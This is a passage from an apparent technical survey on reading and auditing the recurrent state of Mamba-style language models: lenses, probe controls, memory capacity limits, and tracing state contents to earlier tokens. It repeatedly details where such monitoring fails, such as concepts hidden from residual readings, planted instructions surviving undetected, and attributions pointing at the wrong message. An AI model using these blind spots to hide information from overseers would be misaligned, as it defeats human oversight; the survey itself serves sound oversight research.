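The scores above use the best rank at any layer, so they don't measure how long a concept stays readable. Wang and Reid tracked this for a few concepts, token by token. One prompt is "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with", which Mamba-2 correctly continues with Canada. The text never mentions Seattle, where the Space Needle stands.

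At the end of "Needle", both the residual lens and the state lens recover "Seattle". Over the words "its northern border", "Seattle" drops out of the residual lens's top hundred at every layer examined. In block 28's state, however, it stays in first place from "Needle" to the end of the prompt. At the final token, where the model has to produce the answer, "Seattle" returns to first place in the residual stream at a later layer.

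The bottleneck argument predicts this pattern. The residual vector at "border" is used to process that token and doesn't have to contain the city, while the state has to carry whatever the model will use later. An overseer watching only the residual stream would have seen the concept appear, vanish and come back, with no sign of where it had been. However, the trace doesn't show that the state at block 28 supplied the final "Seattle", since other layers' states could have done so. Wang and Reid also chose the example by hand, and another of their prompts shows the opposite pattern, with the concept "May" never entering the state lens's top hundred. Their word-list test doesn't rely on hand-picked stories.

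### Limits of the lens

The experiments cover small models, and the method reads only single tokens. Wang and Reid scored only concepts that the tokenizer represents as one token, which included 394 of the 428 intermediates in the language family and all 103 in the several-steps family. Names, amounts and phrases that take several tokens can at best appear as fragments. Even a perfect reading is a ranked list of words with no grammar. If "transfer", "approve" and "never" all score highly, an overseer cannot tell from the list whether the model has stored an instruction to approve transfers or a warning against approving them.

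The test was also easier than an overseer's task, because Wang and Reid knew to search the 63 rankings for "Seattle". An overseer would not know which entry matters. The top ten entries at every layer add up to as many as 630 words per token, and an overseer could easily miss a concept that appears in only one layer's top ten, which the test counts as a success.

Averaging over contexts also introduces error. Wang and Reid compared the exact Jacobians of the residual stream at 200 positions in Mamba-2, using the cosine, which is 1 when two matrices point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The average cosine between pairs of contexts was 0.033 in the first layer, 0.161 at layer 32 and 0.537 at layer 56, so in the early layers a single average matrix describes hardly any particular context well. The size of the error in the state lens remains unknown, because these measurements concern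 the residual stream at one position at a time, while the fitted lenses also average effects on later positions.

The directions to which the model's output is most sensitive do little to identify the concept, and most of the readable content lies in the many weaker ones. Keeping only a few strong directions would therefore shrink the huge matrix J but lose much of that content. Wang and Reid picked the 16 output directions in each layer on which the residual and state lenses agreed best. In the middle layers of Mamba-2, these directions account for about 66% of the state lens's strength, measured as the sum of its squared entries. Keeping only them cut the joined score on the several-steps family from 0.679 to 0.233, while removing them left it at 0.643.

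For Nemotron, adding the state to the residual reading improved the scores on four of the six families. The KV cache was still unread. Wang and Reid call for tests on larger recurrent models as they become available.

### When a good reading adds nothing

A successful reading can mislead even when the numbers are correct. Fatima, in *When Depth Adds Nothing*, gives a clear example from a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times over a text before answering. The loop repeats computation and does not pass a memory from token to token, so it is not a recurrent state in the sense used here, but in both cases one might hope that inspecting the recurring activations will show what the model is doing.

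Fatima used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a looped transformer with 2.3 million parameters on a task whose input could leak information about the reward. Linear probes on the activations at every pass through the loop then reached an AUROC of 1.0. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 1.0 is perfect. Taken alone, this result suggests that the probes reliably detect when a model exploits the leak.

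Fatima had committed in advance to two kinds of control probe, and both were also perfect. One used the base model from before reinforcement learning, which had not yet learned the behaviour. The other used only the input embeddings, the vectors that enter the model before any layer runs. A single bit recording whether the leak was present in the input reached 0.99. The probes had found the leak in the text, so the loop added nothing that a monitor could not get from the input. The result covers one very small model and one kind of exploit, and Fatima names three other kinds for which probing the loop should be informative. But the control is easy to run, and Fatima argues that every probing study of a recurrent architecture should include it.

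An overseer of a Mamba model would need to compare a probe on the state with something simple computed from the whole text so far, such as a count of each word. A probe on the embedding of token 5,000 would be too easy to beat, because that embedding contains nothing about the ninth email. If the word count detects a planted instruction as well as the probe on the state does, the overseer has learned nothing new about the text from the probe. The probe could still show that the model has kept the instruction, which searching the text cannot establish.

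*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), a single-author study from the University of Trento, shows how much such a baseline can matter. In one test, probes had to identify the type of the innermost bracket still open in a string of nested brackets. A probe given only the current token scored 49.6%, no better than guessing between two types. A probe given only counts of the tokens so far reached 75.5%, even though the correct answer depends on token order, which counts don't record. Jiang then built a test set whose examples matched on all the counts and on the last four tokens, which forced the simple baselines to exactly 50%. On that set, a probe trained to predict the bracket type from the third layer of a four-layer Mamba still scored 80%, so the model must have computed something beyond the counts.

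Jiang also checked whether the probes were powerful enough to fit anything, using a control from Hewitt and Liang (2019) that shuffles the labels between sequences and trains a new probe on them. The shuffled probes did no better than guessing, while the real ones were perfect or nearly so in almost every case. This control detects a probe that memorises its training examples, which is the main danger with a state of 655,000 numbers. It would not have detected Fatima's problem, because shuffling the labels also breaks their connection with the input.

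### Readable information and used information

A probe that passes all of these checks shows that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, researchers often delete the direction the probe found and measure how far the model's performance falls. Jiang shows that this deletion does not remove the information. Jiang deleted the probe's direction from the last layer of a small Mamba trained to track whether a string contains an odd number of ones, then fitted a new probe to what remained. The first probe had scored 0.987, and the new one scored 0.988.

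The reason is that a vector can contain the same fact in two coordinates. A probe may use only the first, and deleting that coordinate leaves the second intact. Jiang's better test repeatedly fits probes and deletes their directions until no linear probe does better than chance or the test reaches a fixed limit. In a pretrained Mamba with 130 million parameters, deleting up to 256 directions this way removed 89% of the model's advantage over guessing on the odd-or-even task, while deleting the same number of random directions removed about 1%. Deleting only the first direction had removed 0.02%, which a researcher could easily have taken as proof that the model didn't use the information the probe read.

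Jiang ran these tests on the residual stream. A recurrent state has far more coordinates, so it has at least as much room to hold the same fact in several places, and a probe that finds one copy may have missed others.

### Where to look depends on the task

An overseer with limited time would like to know which layers to read. Jiang's results are evidence against answering this by probing every layer of a Mamba model and treating the resulting profile as a property of the architecture. The table gives probe accuracy after each layer of four-layer models on the odd-or-even task and on a task that requires working out how deeply a bracket is nested. Accuracy is rescaled so that 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect.

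| Task and model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even, Mamba | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Odd or even, transformer | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Bracket depth, Mamba | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bracket depth, transformer | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the first task, Mamba's readable information is concentrated in the last layer, while the transformer's builds up gradually. On the second, the transformer's information is almost perfectly readable from the first layer, and Mamba's builds up gradually. Jiang describes this as the roles swapping. The change within each architecture is much larger than the difference between the two, and the transformer's 0.66 is an average of four training runs that ranged from 0.27 to 0.95. Jiang presents the pattern as an observation that motivated the study, not as a result, partly because attempts failed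 to predict which tasks behave which way. Larger pretrained models showed the same contrast after fine-tuning on the two tasks.

In another experiment, Jiang trained models on the same bracket strings, some to report the innermost open bracket and others to report the depth. On the matched test set, the type of the innermost bracket was readable with 80% accuracy from the third layer of the first group's Mamba models, but only at chance (50%) in the second group's. The information readable from a layer can therefore depend on what the model was trained to predict, even with the same text and architecture. The difference disappeared in larger pretrained models when Jiang compared them at equal task accuracy, so it may partly reflect how far training had progressed.

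By contrast, *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) calls Mamba's layer profile a core architectural signature. It measures how strongly different layers influence the model and finds that influence is concentrated in the middle and late layers. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the last third of the layers had about 6.7 times the influence of the first third. In the 130-million-parameter model, the ratio reached 11.4 on complex tasks. The two studies can both be right about their measurements, because influence is not the same as readability. But the pattern could still come from the prompts, even though it recurs across sizes of Mamba, and Jiang's work shows why researchers should vary the task before calling it a trait of the architecture.

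Jiang's probes read the residual stream, but Wang and Reid found a similar dependence when they read the state. On the several-steps, language and arithmetic families, the best state readings came from earlier layers than the best residual readings, while on typo correction the order was often reversed. An overseer who chose layers by testing arithmetic could be reading too early or too late for other kinds of content, and would do better to fit a lens to every layer, though this takes more work.

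## Judging what the state does not hold

An auditor often has to confirm that a model no longer retains something, such as an access code that appeared early in an email thread and was later withdrawn by the user, or a planted instruction that an engineer has removed. One convincing reading of the state can prove that it contains the code, but failing to find the code is much weaker evidence that it is gone.

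The absence of information from the state can be defined exactly. Suppose two copies of the thread differ only in the code, which is 4719 in one and 8302 in the other. If both produce exactly the same recurrent states and convolution buffers, the model has kept no record of which code it read. In practice, some trace of the difference usually remains, and the auditor has to judge whether it is too faint for the model to use.

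### Why limited capacity only half helps

Unlike a full KV cache, a recurrent state has a fixed size, so it can't retain everything from a long enough text. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this limit. If a recurrent model's state consists of S numbers with b bits each, then S × b must grow at least in proportion to n log V for the model to reliably recall n facts from a vocabulary of V words. If the state is too small for that, no decoder can reliably recover all the facts.

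The limit applies to the whole set of facts, though, and an audit usually concerns just one, such as a four-digit code that takes only about 13 bits. Even when a text contains far more information than the state can hold, the state could still hold the code. The facts it does hold are also superposed, which makes them harder to read.

### Reading one pair out of many

The simplest case is plain linear attention, whose state after n key-value pairs is

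S = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

Suppose that every key and value has length one, and that the keys point in random directions in a space of d dimensions. Reading with the key of pair i returns

S kᵢ = vᵢ + Σⱼ (kⱼ·kᵢ) vⱼ, for j ≠ i

The reader wants vᵢ, but every other value comes along too, weighted by the overlap between its key and kᵢ. A random unit vector spreads its squared length evenly over d directions on average, so each squared overlap averages 1/d. Overlaps are positive as often as negative, which makes the cross terms average out to zero. The interference therefore has an expected squared length of

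(n − 1)/d

With d = 128, the squared length of the interference is 0.25 for 33 pairs, a quarter of the value's squared length. For 129 pairs it is 1, so the interference is as strong as the value.

A reader with a list of possible values can still pick out the right one at that point. Suppose the values also have 128 dimensions, and the reader takes the dot product of the result with each of 50,000 candidates. The right candidate scores about 1. The wrong ones score 0 on average, give or take 0.125, because the interference is spread over 128 dimensions and little of it points towards any one candidate. The highest-scoring wrong candidate reaches only about 0.58, so the right one almost always scores highest.

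Koren and colleagues derive a formula for this kind of recall. With N-dimensional keys and D-dimensional values, the probability of answering a single question correctly is roughly

p ≈ Φ(√(ND/(n + N)) − √(2 log V))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The first square root measures how far the right candidate stands out from the noise. The other estimates how high the best wrong candidate is likely to reach. Setting N and D to 128 and V to 50,000 gives these predictions:

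| Pairs stored | Expected squared interference | Predicted recall |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 0.25 | over 99.9% |
| 129 | 1.0 | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 2.3 | 94% |
| 600 | 4.7 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 7.8 | 20% |
| 2,000 | 15.6 | 3% |

Recall declines gradually, so an auditor cannot pick a number of pairs at which the state is full and the oldest items are lost. Even the 3% recall in the last row is far above the 0.002% expected from random guessing.

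Koren and colleagues tested the formula by training small one-layer models with many combinations of N and D, and the measured accuracy closely followed the predicted curve. With vocabularies of up to 50,000 words, accuracy fell somewhat faster than predicted as the vocabulary grew. They report the best of several training runs for each size because they wanted to know what a model of that size could achieve, so an ordinary run may do worse. The simplified model behind the formula also has no decay.

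Decay does make old items effectively disappear. If the same 128-by-128 state keeps 99% of its content at each token and adds one new pair each time, the interference levels off at about 0.39. A value written 130 tokens ago has 27% of its original strength, and the comparison with 50,000 candidates identifies it only about half the time. After 500 tokens, less than 1% is left, and a lookup returns almost pure noise. These figures assume a constant decay rate, but Mamba's rate varies with the text.

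Overwriting can also leave a remainder. Suppose a delta-rule layer holds only the old code v under a key k, and a later message gives a new code v′ under a key k′. If the keys have length one and overlap by c, then after a full-strength write the old key returns

(1 − c²)v + cv′

The old code disappears completely if the two keys are the same. If they overlap by only 0.5, three quarters of the old code remains, even though the text plainly stated that the code had changed.

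### Contents that look like noise without the key

In all these lookups, the reader had the right key. A random key unrelated to any stored pair returns a faint mixture of all n values, with an expected squared length of n/d and no value standing out. A reader who knows the key can therefore get a clear answer from a state that looks like noise to anyone without it.

Koren and colleagues also found this in trained models. They removed the gating, nonlinear steps and decay from a Mamba layer, leaving linear attention preceded by a convolution two tokens wide. They trained this simplified layer on lists of key-value pairs followed by questions. The convolution joins each token to the one before it, so a value enters the state together with its key. When they removed the convolution, recall failed completely. They compare the trained layer's state to a hash table, which stores each item under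 a short code computed from its key.

In their plots, the raw state has no visible pattern. They then multiplied it on one side by the map that turns words into queries, and on the other by the map that turns the layer's output into scores over the vocabulary. The resulting matrix has a cell for every possible pair of words, and the pairs from the text stand out clearly. An auditor therefore can't assume that a state is empty because it looks random.

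This projection in effect tests every key at once. It works in a one-layer model because each key depends on a single word. In layer 30 of a language model, the key comes from a residual stream that already contains information from earlier text, so "access code" may have a different key in every email thread. An auditor still has the layer's own maps but can't list all the keys in advance, because they don't know which inputs to feed the maps.

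The model can produce the query itself if someone asks it a question. Koren and colleagues tried this on pretrained Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Each prompt listed random eight-letter keys with five-digit values and ended with one of the keys, and the model had to continue with the matching value. Accuracy fell at every model size as the number of pairs rose. The largest model retained the most, but retention did not consistently increase with size among the smaller ones. The theory also predicts a decline, but these results don't establish that its formula gives the right numbers for ordinary text.

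Extra layers added storage in the simplified models, where recall depended on the state size per layer multiplied by the number of layers. Four layers with a state dimension of 3 did about as well as one layer with a dimension of 12.

### What a trained decoder fails to recover

An auditor who has no keys can train a second model to turn the whole state back into text. Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, did this to find out which kinds of text Mamba tends to lose. They ran passages of 4 to 256 tokens through frozen, pretrained Mamba models with 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters. A decoder, which started as a copy of the same model, then had to reconstruct each passage from the final recurrent states and convolution buffers of every layer. They trained a separate decoder for each passage length, on text from Mamba's training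 data.

They scored the results by the overlap between the original and reconstructed text, on a scale from 0 to 100. For the 130-million-parameter model, the score was 98.6 at 4 tokens, 85.0 at 128 and 66.6 at 256. They also measured omission rates, the share of a token's occurrences that were missing from the reconstruction. These are some of the results at 256 tokens:

| Material | Measure | 130M model | 1.4B model |
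|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in news text | Omission rate | 50.8% | 22.7% |
| Names of organisations in news text | Omission rate | 35.8% | 12.3% |
| General web text | Overlap score | 69.7 | – |
| Mathematics problems | Overlap score | 41.6 | – |
| Tweets in Standard American English | Overlap score | 65.3 | – |
| Matching tweets in African American Vernacular English | Overlap score | 59.7 | – |
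| Random number tokens | Overlap score | 0.5 | – |

Numbers had the highest omission rate of any part of speech in both models. When the decoder got a number wrong, most of the digits were usually wrong, as when it wrote 57 for 42. Hossain and colleagues link these losses to rarity in training. In a sample of Mamba's training data, each distinct number appeared 14 times on average, while each distinct determiner, such as "the", appeared about 16,000 times. Determiners had the lowest omission rate. Omissions were also more common in passages that Mamba predicted poorly.

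These results could reflect information the state lost, information the decoder couldn't read, or both. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that decoder errors must be too small to overturn their findings because the method reproduces earlier results, such as the decline with length. That agreement supports the broad trend, but a decoder that was less accurate on long passages would produce the same decline.

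The size of the state is also a reason for caution. The smallest model's state has 24 layers of 1,536 channels, with 16 numbers per channel. That makes 589,824 numbers, or 2,304 per token for a 256-token passage, far more than it takes to identify a token. Mamba may still not have stored the tokens in a recoverable form, but a lack of space can't explain the score of 0.5 on random numbers. The decoder was also trained on ordinary text, where long runs of random numbers are rare.

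A decoder of this kind is a language model, so it can often guess "the" without any help from the state. A low omission rate for determiners therefore doesn't prove that the state kept them. Running the decoder from a blank state, or from the state of an unrelated passage, would show how much it can fill in by itself.

The evidence is inconsistent on whether older tokens are more likely to be missing from the state. Hossain and colleagues write that the decoder omitted tokens at the start of a passage up to six times as often as those at the end, but the caption of the figure they cite describes more errors at later positions. When a decoder writes one token at a time, an early mistake can misalign the rest of its output with the passage, causing later errors even if the state kept every token.

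The most worrying result for an audit is that the method does worst on content an auditor is likely to look for. Access codes and account numbers consist of digits, and confidential business often involves the names of organisations. The 130-million-parameter model's decoder omitted about half of the numbers in ordinary news text, so an auditor learns little from a reconstruction that leaves out an access code.

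### Eighty words and a birthstone

In Wang and Reid's test with 80-word lists, reading more layers of Mamba-1 raised the count from 0.3 words to 7.5. The test also shows how much such a count depends on the method of counting. One of their prompts asks the model to remember a list of 20 countries, then 20 first names, 20 surnames and 20 cities. The prompt ends with the list, and the model never has to recite it. At each comma, Wang and Reid counted how many of the words so far could be read from the state, then averaged these counts over the last quarter of the list.

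Those two counts include only words that reached the state lens's top five in some layer. Wang and Reid also applied a method called pursuit to all 63 available layers. Pursuit treats the lens's output as a sum of up to 25 word directions with positive weights and looks for list words among them. It found 18.7 words.

The model had read about 70 words on average at the points where Wang and Reid counted. It therefore appeared to retain either almost nothing, a tenth of the list, or a quarter of it, depending on which layers they read and how they counted. None of the three figures measures Mamba's memory, as Wang and Reid acknowledge. The highest figure is not necessarily the most accurate, because pursuit can pick out up to 25 words in every layer, and some of them could match the list by luck or association. Counting the countries and cities it picks out that were never on the list would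 give a baseline for such matches.

A low count does not prove that a model has forgotten the words. The top-five method found only 2.1 words in the residual stream of Pythia, a transformer, but Pythia's KV cache still had entries for every word on the list. Mamba has no such cache to check, and its state could still hold words that the lens misses.

Wang and Reid asked Mamba-2 for the number of the month whose birthstone is the emerald. The model correctly answered 5, which suggests that it first worked out "May". But "May" never entered the state lens's top hundred, and it became prominent in the residual stream only near the end of the prompt.

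The state might have held "May" in a form the lens couldn't read. It might also never have held the month, and the model could have carried "emerald" forward and worked out the month at the end from knowledge in its weights. Wang and Reid's measurements don't show which explanation is correct.

If the model did work out the month late, the reading was correct but would still have misled an auditor who wanted to know whether the model could use "May". A model whose state no longer holds a client's name may be able to work it out from the client's address and the date of a merger. An audit for a secret therefore has to cover both the secret and the facts from which the model could reconstruct it.

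### What an empty reading supports

On its own, an empty reading shows only that a particular method, applied to particular layers with a particular threshold, did not find the item. How strongly it suggests that the item is absent depends on how often the method finds items that are present. Suppose an auditor thinks that the code is as likely to be there as not, and that the method never reports a code that isn't there. If the method detects 95% of the codes that are present, an empty reading lowers the probability that this one is present from 50% to about 5%. If it detects 10%, the probability falls only to about 47%.

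The auditor can estimate the detection rate by planting codes in similar threads, at a similar distance from the end, and checking how many the method finds. Some planted codes may be gone from the state, and counting those as misses would understate the detection rate. The auditor can therefore load a copy of each saved state, prompt the model for the code, and keep only the cases where it answers correctly, because the code is still present in those cases. The estimate then covers only codes that the model can produce when prompted, and fainter traces may be harder to detect.

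Asking the model about the real code in many wordings is also worthwhile, because each wording produces different queries and may match a key that the others miss. A correct answer shows that the state holds the code. A wrong answer or a refusal is weaker evidence that the information is absent, especially for an instruction, which may take effect only after a phrase that the auditor has not thought to try. The auditor should load a fresh copy of the saved state for each question, because each question writes to the state.

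A claim that the code is absent should also be based on checking every place that could hold it, not just some of the layers. A decoder trained to recover access codes is likely to be more sensitive than a general lens that scores single words.

The most direct test uses the two threads that differ only in the code. The auditor runs the model on both and subtracts one set of states from the other. If the difference is exactly zero everywhere, that particular choice of code has left no trace, and the auditor needs no lens or key to show it. If it isn't zero, the auditor can continue both runs with the same questions and compare the probabilities that the model gives to each next word. Small differences in these probabilities across many questions are good evidence that the model can no longer use the code, although an untested question could still bring it out.

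Testing several replacement codes guards against choosing one that the model happens to process much like the original. These comparisons show only whether the model kept the digits. To find out whether it kept the fact that someone sent a code, the auditor also needs a version of the thread without that message. All these tests require the original text, so an auditor who has only a saved state must rely on readings of the state and questions to the model.

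## Tracing the state's contents to earlier tokens

If a lens decodes "transfer" from the state after a long email thread, the overseer still has to find out which message led to it, because all the messages are stored in the same array. An overseer who has the text can separate each message's contribution, but the result shows less than it seems to.

### Unrolling the update

Each layer computes its state as sₜ = Aₜ sₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ, starting from zero. The first three states are

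s₁ = B₁x₁

s₂ = A₂B₁x₁ + B₂x₂

s₃ = A₃A₂B₁x₁ + A₃B₂x₂ + B₃x₃

Each token's write remains in the sum as a term of its own, multiplied by the decays of all the tokens after it. At token t the state is therefore

sₜ = Σⱼ (Aₜ Aₜ₋₁ … Aⱼ₊₁) Bⱼ xⱼ, for j ≤ t

The layer's output is yₜ = Cₜ sₜ, so it is also a sum over past tokens:

yₜ = Σⱼ aₜⱼ xⱼ, where aₜⱼ = Cₜ (Aₜ … Aⱼ₊₁) Bⱼ

An attention head computes a weighted sum of the same form. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) derives these weights for Mamba and arranges them in what it calls hidden attention matrices. It likens B to a key and C to a query. The product of decays, which has no counterpart in standard attention, lowers a token's weight as later tokens arrive. The weights can also be negative and need not sum to one, because Mamba applies no softmax to them.

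A single cell of the state is enough to show how the split works. Suppose three tokens write 2, 1 and 0.4 into it. The second token's decay is 0.5 and the third's is 0.9, so the cell holds 2, then 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2, then 0.9 × 2 + 0.4 = 2.2. The final 2.2 consists of these shares:

| Token | Written | Later decays | Share of the final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Second | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
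| Third | 0.4 | none | 0.4 |

The first token wrote twice as much as the second, but they end up with equal shares.

### Why the state alone does not reveal its sources

Now suppose that the first two tokens write nothing and the third writes 2.2. The cell again holds 2.2, but all of it comes from the third token. Because both histories leave the same value in the cell, the shares in the table depend on what each token wrote during the run and cannot be recovered from the state alone.

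A real layer has tens of thousands of cells or more, and two different texts will rarely produce the same numbers in all of them, so the state might identify the text in principle even though each cell is ambiguous. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) makes a similar claim about the map from prompts to hidden states in transformers. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that the proof holds under conditions that GPT-2 meets, and that the difficulty is recovering the text efficiently. However, the hidden states in the second study include one vector for every token, so they grow with the text, and the result doesn't apply to a fixed-size state.

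A recurrent network can also be designed to keep its inputs separate. *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network whose state has one slot per input. Each new input goes into the first slot, and the older ones move along. If the network's weight matrix and nonlinear function are invertible, an analyst can recover every input exactly from the final state. Recurrence alone therefore doesn't cause the ambiguity, which comes from limited capacity and how a layer writes to its state. But a state with a slot for every token has to grow with the text, as a KV cache does.

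An overseer who logged the run can compute each earlier token's contribution to the state exactly, apart from rounding. In Mamba-1, each layer computes B, C and the step size from x, so a log of x is enough to reconstruct every decay and every write. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, that log holds 5,120 numbers per layer for each token, or 327,680 across the 64 layers, which is twice what Pythia-2.8B adds to its cache per token. A complete log grows with every token, so the advantage of constant size is lost, and saving the text to replay later takes less storage.

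The replay can group tokens by email. With 30 emails, the overseer can give each layer 30 arrays instead of one. At every token, all 30 arrays decay by the amount the layer computed in the normal run, and the new write goes only into the current email's array. Because the update is linear in the state, the arrays add up to the real state. The overseer could then apply the lens's matrix to each array to see which email contributed most to the score for "transfer", at least before the final normalisation, which acts on the whole sum.

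### Tokens that erase other tokens

In Mamba, the decays depend on the text, but an exact split treats them as fixed. In the example, the second token halved what the first had written. If a neutral token with a decay of 1 had taken its place and written nothing, the cell would have stayed at 2 and then become 0.9 × 2 + 0.4 = 2.2, the same as before. The second token therefore made no difference to the final number, but the split assigns it 0.9. Its write added 0.9 and its decay removed 0.9 from the first token's share, and the split attributes only the addition to it.

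This is a serious gap for an overseer. If the ninth email contained a warning about transfers and the twelfth caused the layers to clear it, splitting the final state into contributions from earlier tokens shows that little of the ninth email remains, but not that the twelfth email was the reason.

The most widely used tracing method for Mamba has the same gap, by design. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from a model's output score and works backwards, dividing the score at each step among that step's inputs. The total should stay the same at every step back to the tokens. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) began with the simplest version, which multiplies each input by the gradient of the output with respect to that input, and found that the total changed at three kinds of step.

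The simple method gives the wrong total credit in three parts of a Mamba layer. The first is the gate, which multiplies the output of the recurrent part by a second signal. If the two factors are 3 and 2, their product is 6, but the method gives each factor a credit of 6, for a total of 12. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues correct this by halving each factor's credit. The second is an activation function called SiLU. The third is the recurrent update itself, where the method credits A, B and C in addition to the state and the input. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues restored the total there by treating A, B and C as constants. As a result, a token gets credit for the information it added to the state, but not for its effect on how much information the state kept from other tokens.

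Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, include the missing credit by comparing two runs. In one, the model scores a fixed response after the original prompt. In the other, it scores the same response after a prompt in which an end-of-text token has replaced each token under study. The method then passes the difference between the two scores back through the network. Gradients describe the effect of a very small change, whereas replacing a word is a large one, so DeltaTrace uses the slope between the values in the two runs. If a multiplication has inputs a and b, it splits the change in the product as

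Δ(ab) = b̄ Δa + ā Δb

where the bars mark averages over the two runs. The two parts always add up to the measured change.

In the three-token example, comparing the run with one that uses the neutral version of the second token gives that token +0.9 for its write and −0.9 for its decay, which correctly sum to zero. For Gated DeltaNet layers, Liang and colleagues pass credit through the keys, values, queries and both gates. One gate controls how much of the old state the layer retains, and the other controls how strongly it writes.

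The answer still depends on some choices. When two inputs change together, the data don't determine how to divide their joint effect, so an equal split is a convention. Each measured contribution is also relative to the replacement token. An end-of-text token, for example, may itself cause a layer to clear its state.

### From layer inputs to words

The split is exact for the inputs xⱼ to one layer's recurrent part, but not for the tokens of the text, because the short convolution has already mixed neighbouring positions and SiLU has transformed the mixture. If two tokens each contribute 1 to the mixture, SiLU turns their sum, 2, into about 1.76. Applied to each contribution separately, it gives about 0.73, or 1.46 in total. The remaining 0.30 depends on both tokens together.

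Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LATIM*, deal with this by applying SiLU to each token's part separately and accepting the error. This was the most accurate of the approximations they tried. In a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters, the average error was 0.21 in the first third of the layers and 0.57 in the last third. They also continued training a version without SiLU at this step. That version had zero error, and its translations scored 83.3 on a standard quality measure, against 83.4 for the original. This suggests that developers could make Mamba easier to trace with almost no loss in quality, though the evidence comes from one small model on one translation task.

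Above the first layer, x has already passed through the states of lower layers. At position 40 in layer 30, it may contain information from position 3, but the split at layer 30 attributes all of that information to position 40. Ali and colleagues handle this with rollout, a method from transformer research. They average the hidden attention matrices within each layer, add an identity matrix to represent the residual stream, and multiply the results across layers. The product estimates how much each original token influenced each position by any route.

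The averaging is a weak point because Mamba has so many matrices. Each attention head in a transformer produces one matrix. Each channel of a Mamba-1 layer produces one for every number in its state, and these add up to a single matrix for the channel. Ali and colleagues compare a small vision Mamba with 384 channels to a transformer of similar size with 3 heads, and conclude that Mamba has about three orders of magnitude more matrices. Even counting only one per channel, each layer of Mamba-1 2.8B has 5,120, which is too many for a person to look through. Averaging them can hide a great deal, since a weight of 0.6 in one channel and −0.6 in another cancel out.

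Mamba-2 eases this problem by grouping channels into heads. The channels in a head share the same decay, B and C, so they all have the same matrix. If each head has 64 channels, a layer as wide as the one in Mamba-1 2.8B has 80 matrices to inspect. In *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024) extended the method to include most of the layer's other components in the matrices, and applied it to other designs such as RWKV. They report that the fuller version outperformed the earlier one for Mamba.

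### Delta-rule layers

At each token, Mamba-2 multiplies each head's state by a single number, so every earlier token's share shrinks by the same factor. The delta rule multiplies the state by a full matrix, I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ, so a new token's effect on an earlier token's share depends on both tokens' keys. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) gives the steps of a typical layer of this kind, which scales each key to length one before using it.

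Suppose such a layer starts empty and writes two values, v₁ and then v₂, under the same key k with strength 0.5. The states are

S₁ = 0.5 v₁kᵀ

S₂ = 0.5 v₁kᵀ(I − 0.5 kkᵀ) + 0.5 v₂kᵀ = 0.25 v₁kᵀ + 0.5 v₂kᵀ

A lookup under k returns a quarter of the first value and half of the second. Anything stored under a key at right angles to k is unchanged. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out that the extra shrinking in Gated DeltaNet makes forgetting less selective. *SinkState* (2026) reports that the layers in Moonshot AI's Kimi models let the shrinking differ between coordinates of the key. In all of these designs, the state is still a sum with one term per past token, each multiplied by the carry-over matrices of the tokens after it. *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (2026) gives this general form for linear attention. For any query, the weight on each past value is still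 a single number.

These weights can be misleading, however. Take a first key k₁ = (1, 0), a second key k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and a query q = (0, 1), with both writes at full strength. After the first write, the query returns nothing, because it is at right angles to k₁. After the second write, it returns

−0.48 v₁ + 0.8 v₂

The second write partly erased the first in a direction that also affects this query, so the lookup now returns a negative amount of v₁. The split assigns the −0.48 to the first token, although the lookup would contain no v₁ if the second token had written nothing. Such side effects are probably common with thousands of overlapping keys, and an overseer who takes a large weight to mean that the token supplied the information could investigate the wrong message.

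### Testing by deletion

One way to test a tracing method is to delete the tokens it ranks highest and check whether the output changes more than it does after deleting the lowest-ranked ones. Ali and colleagues did this with image models, which process an image as a series of patches, by blacking out patches and measuring the area under the accuracy curve. When they removed the most relevant patches first, the average hidden attention weights scored 17.3 for Mamba, and ordinary attention weights scored 20.7 for a transformer (lower is better). When they removed the least relevant patches first, Mamba scored 34.0 and the transformer 40.8 (higher is better). With a more elaborate method that also uses gradients, the transformer did better on both tests.

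Mamba's figures were lower in both directions for the simple weights, but Ali and colleagues note that this may only mean that blacked-out patches disturb it more. They also warn that such scores compare methods on the same model, not the explainability of different models. In a smaller test on film reviews, their method did about as well on a 130-million-parameter Mamba as a similar method did on BERT, an older transformer.

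Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran a deletion test with several methods on the same Mamba models. The score is the gap between the curve for removing the least relevant parts first and the curve for removing the most relevant first, so higher is better:

| Method | Film reviews, Mamba 130M | Film reviews, Mamba 2.8B | Images, vision Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.078 | −0.043 | −0.018 |
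| Hidden attention, rollout | 0.657 | 0.452 | 2.427 |
| Hidden attention with gradients | 1.190 | 0.341 | 2.676 |
| LRP without the rules for Mamba | – | 0.820 | 2.548 |
| MambaLRP | 1.978 | 1.157 | 4.715 |
| MambaLRP without the rule for the state update | 0.577 | – | 0.144 |

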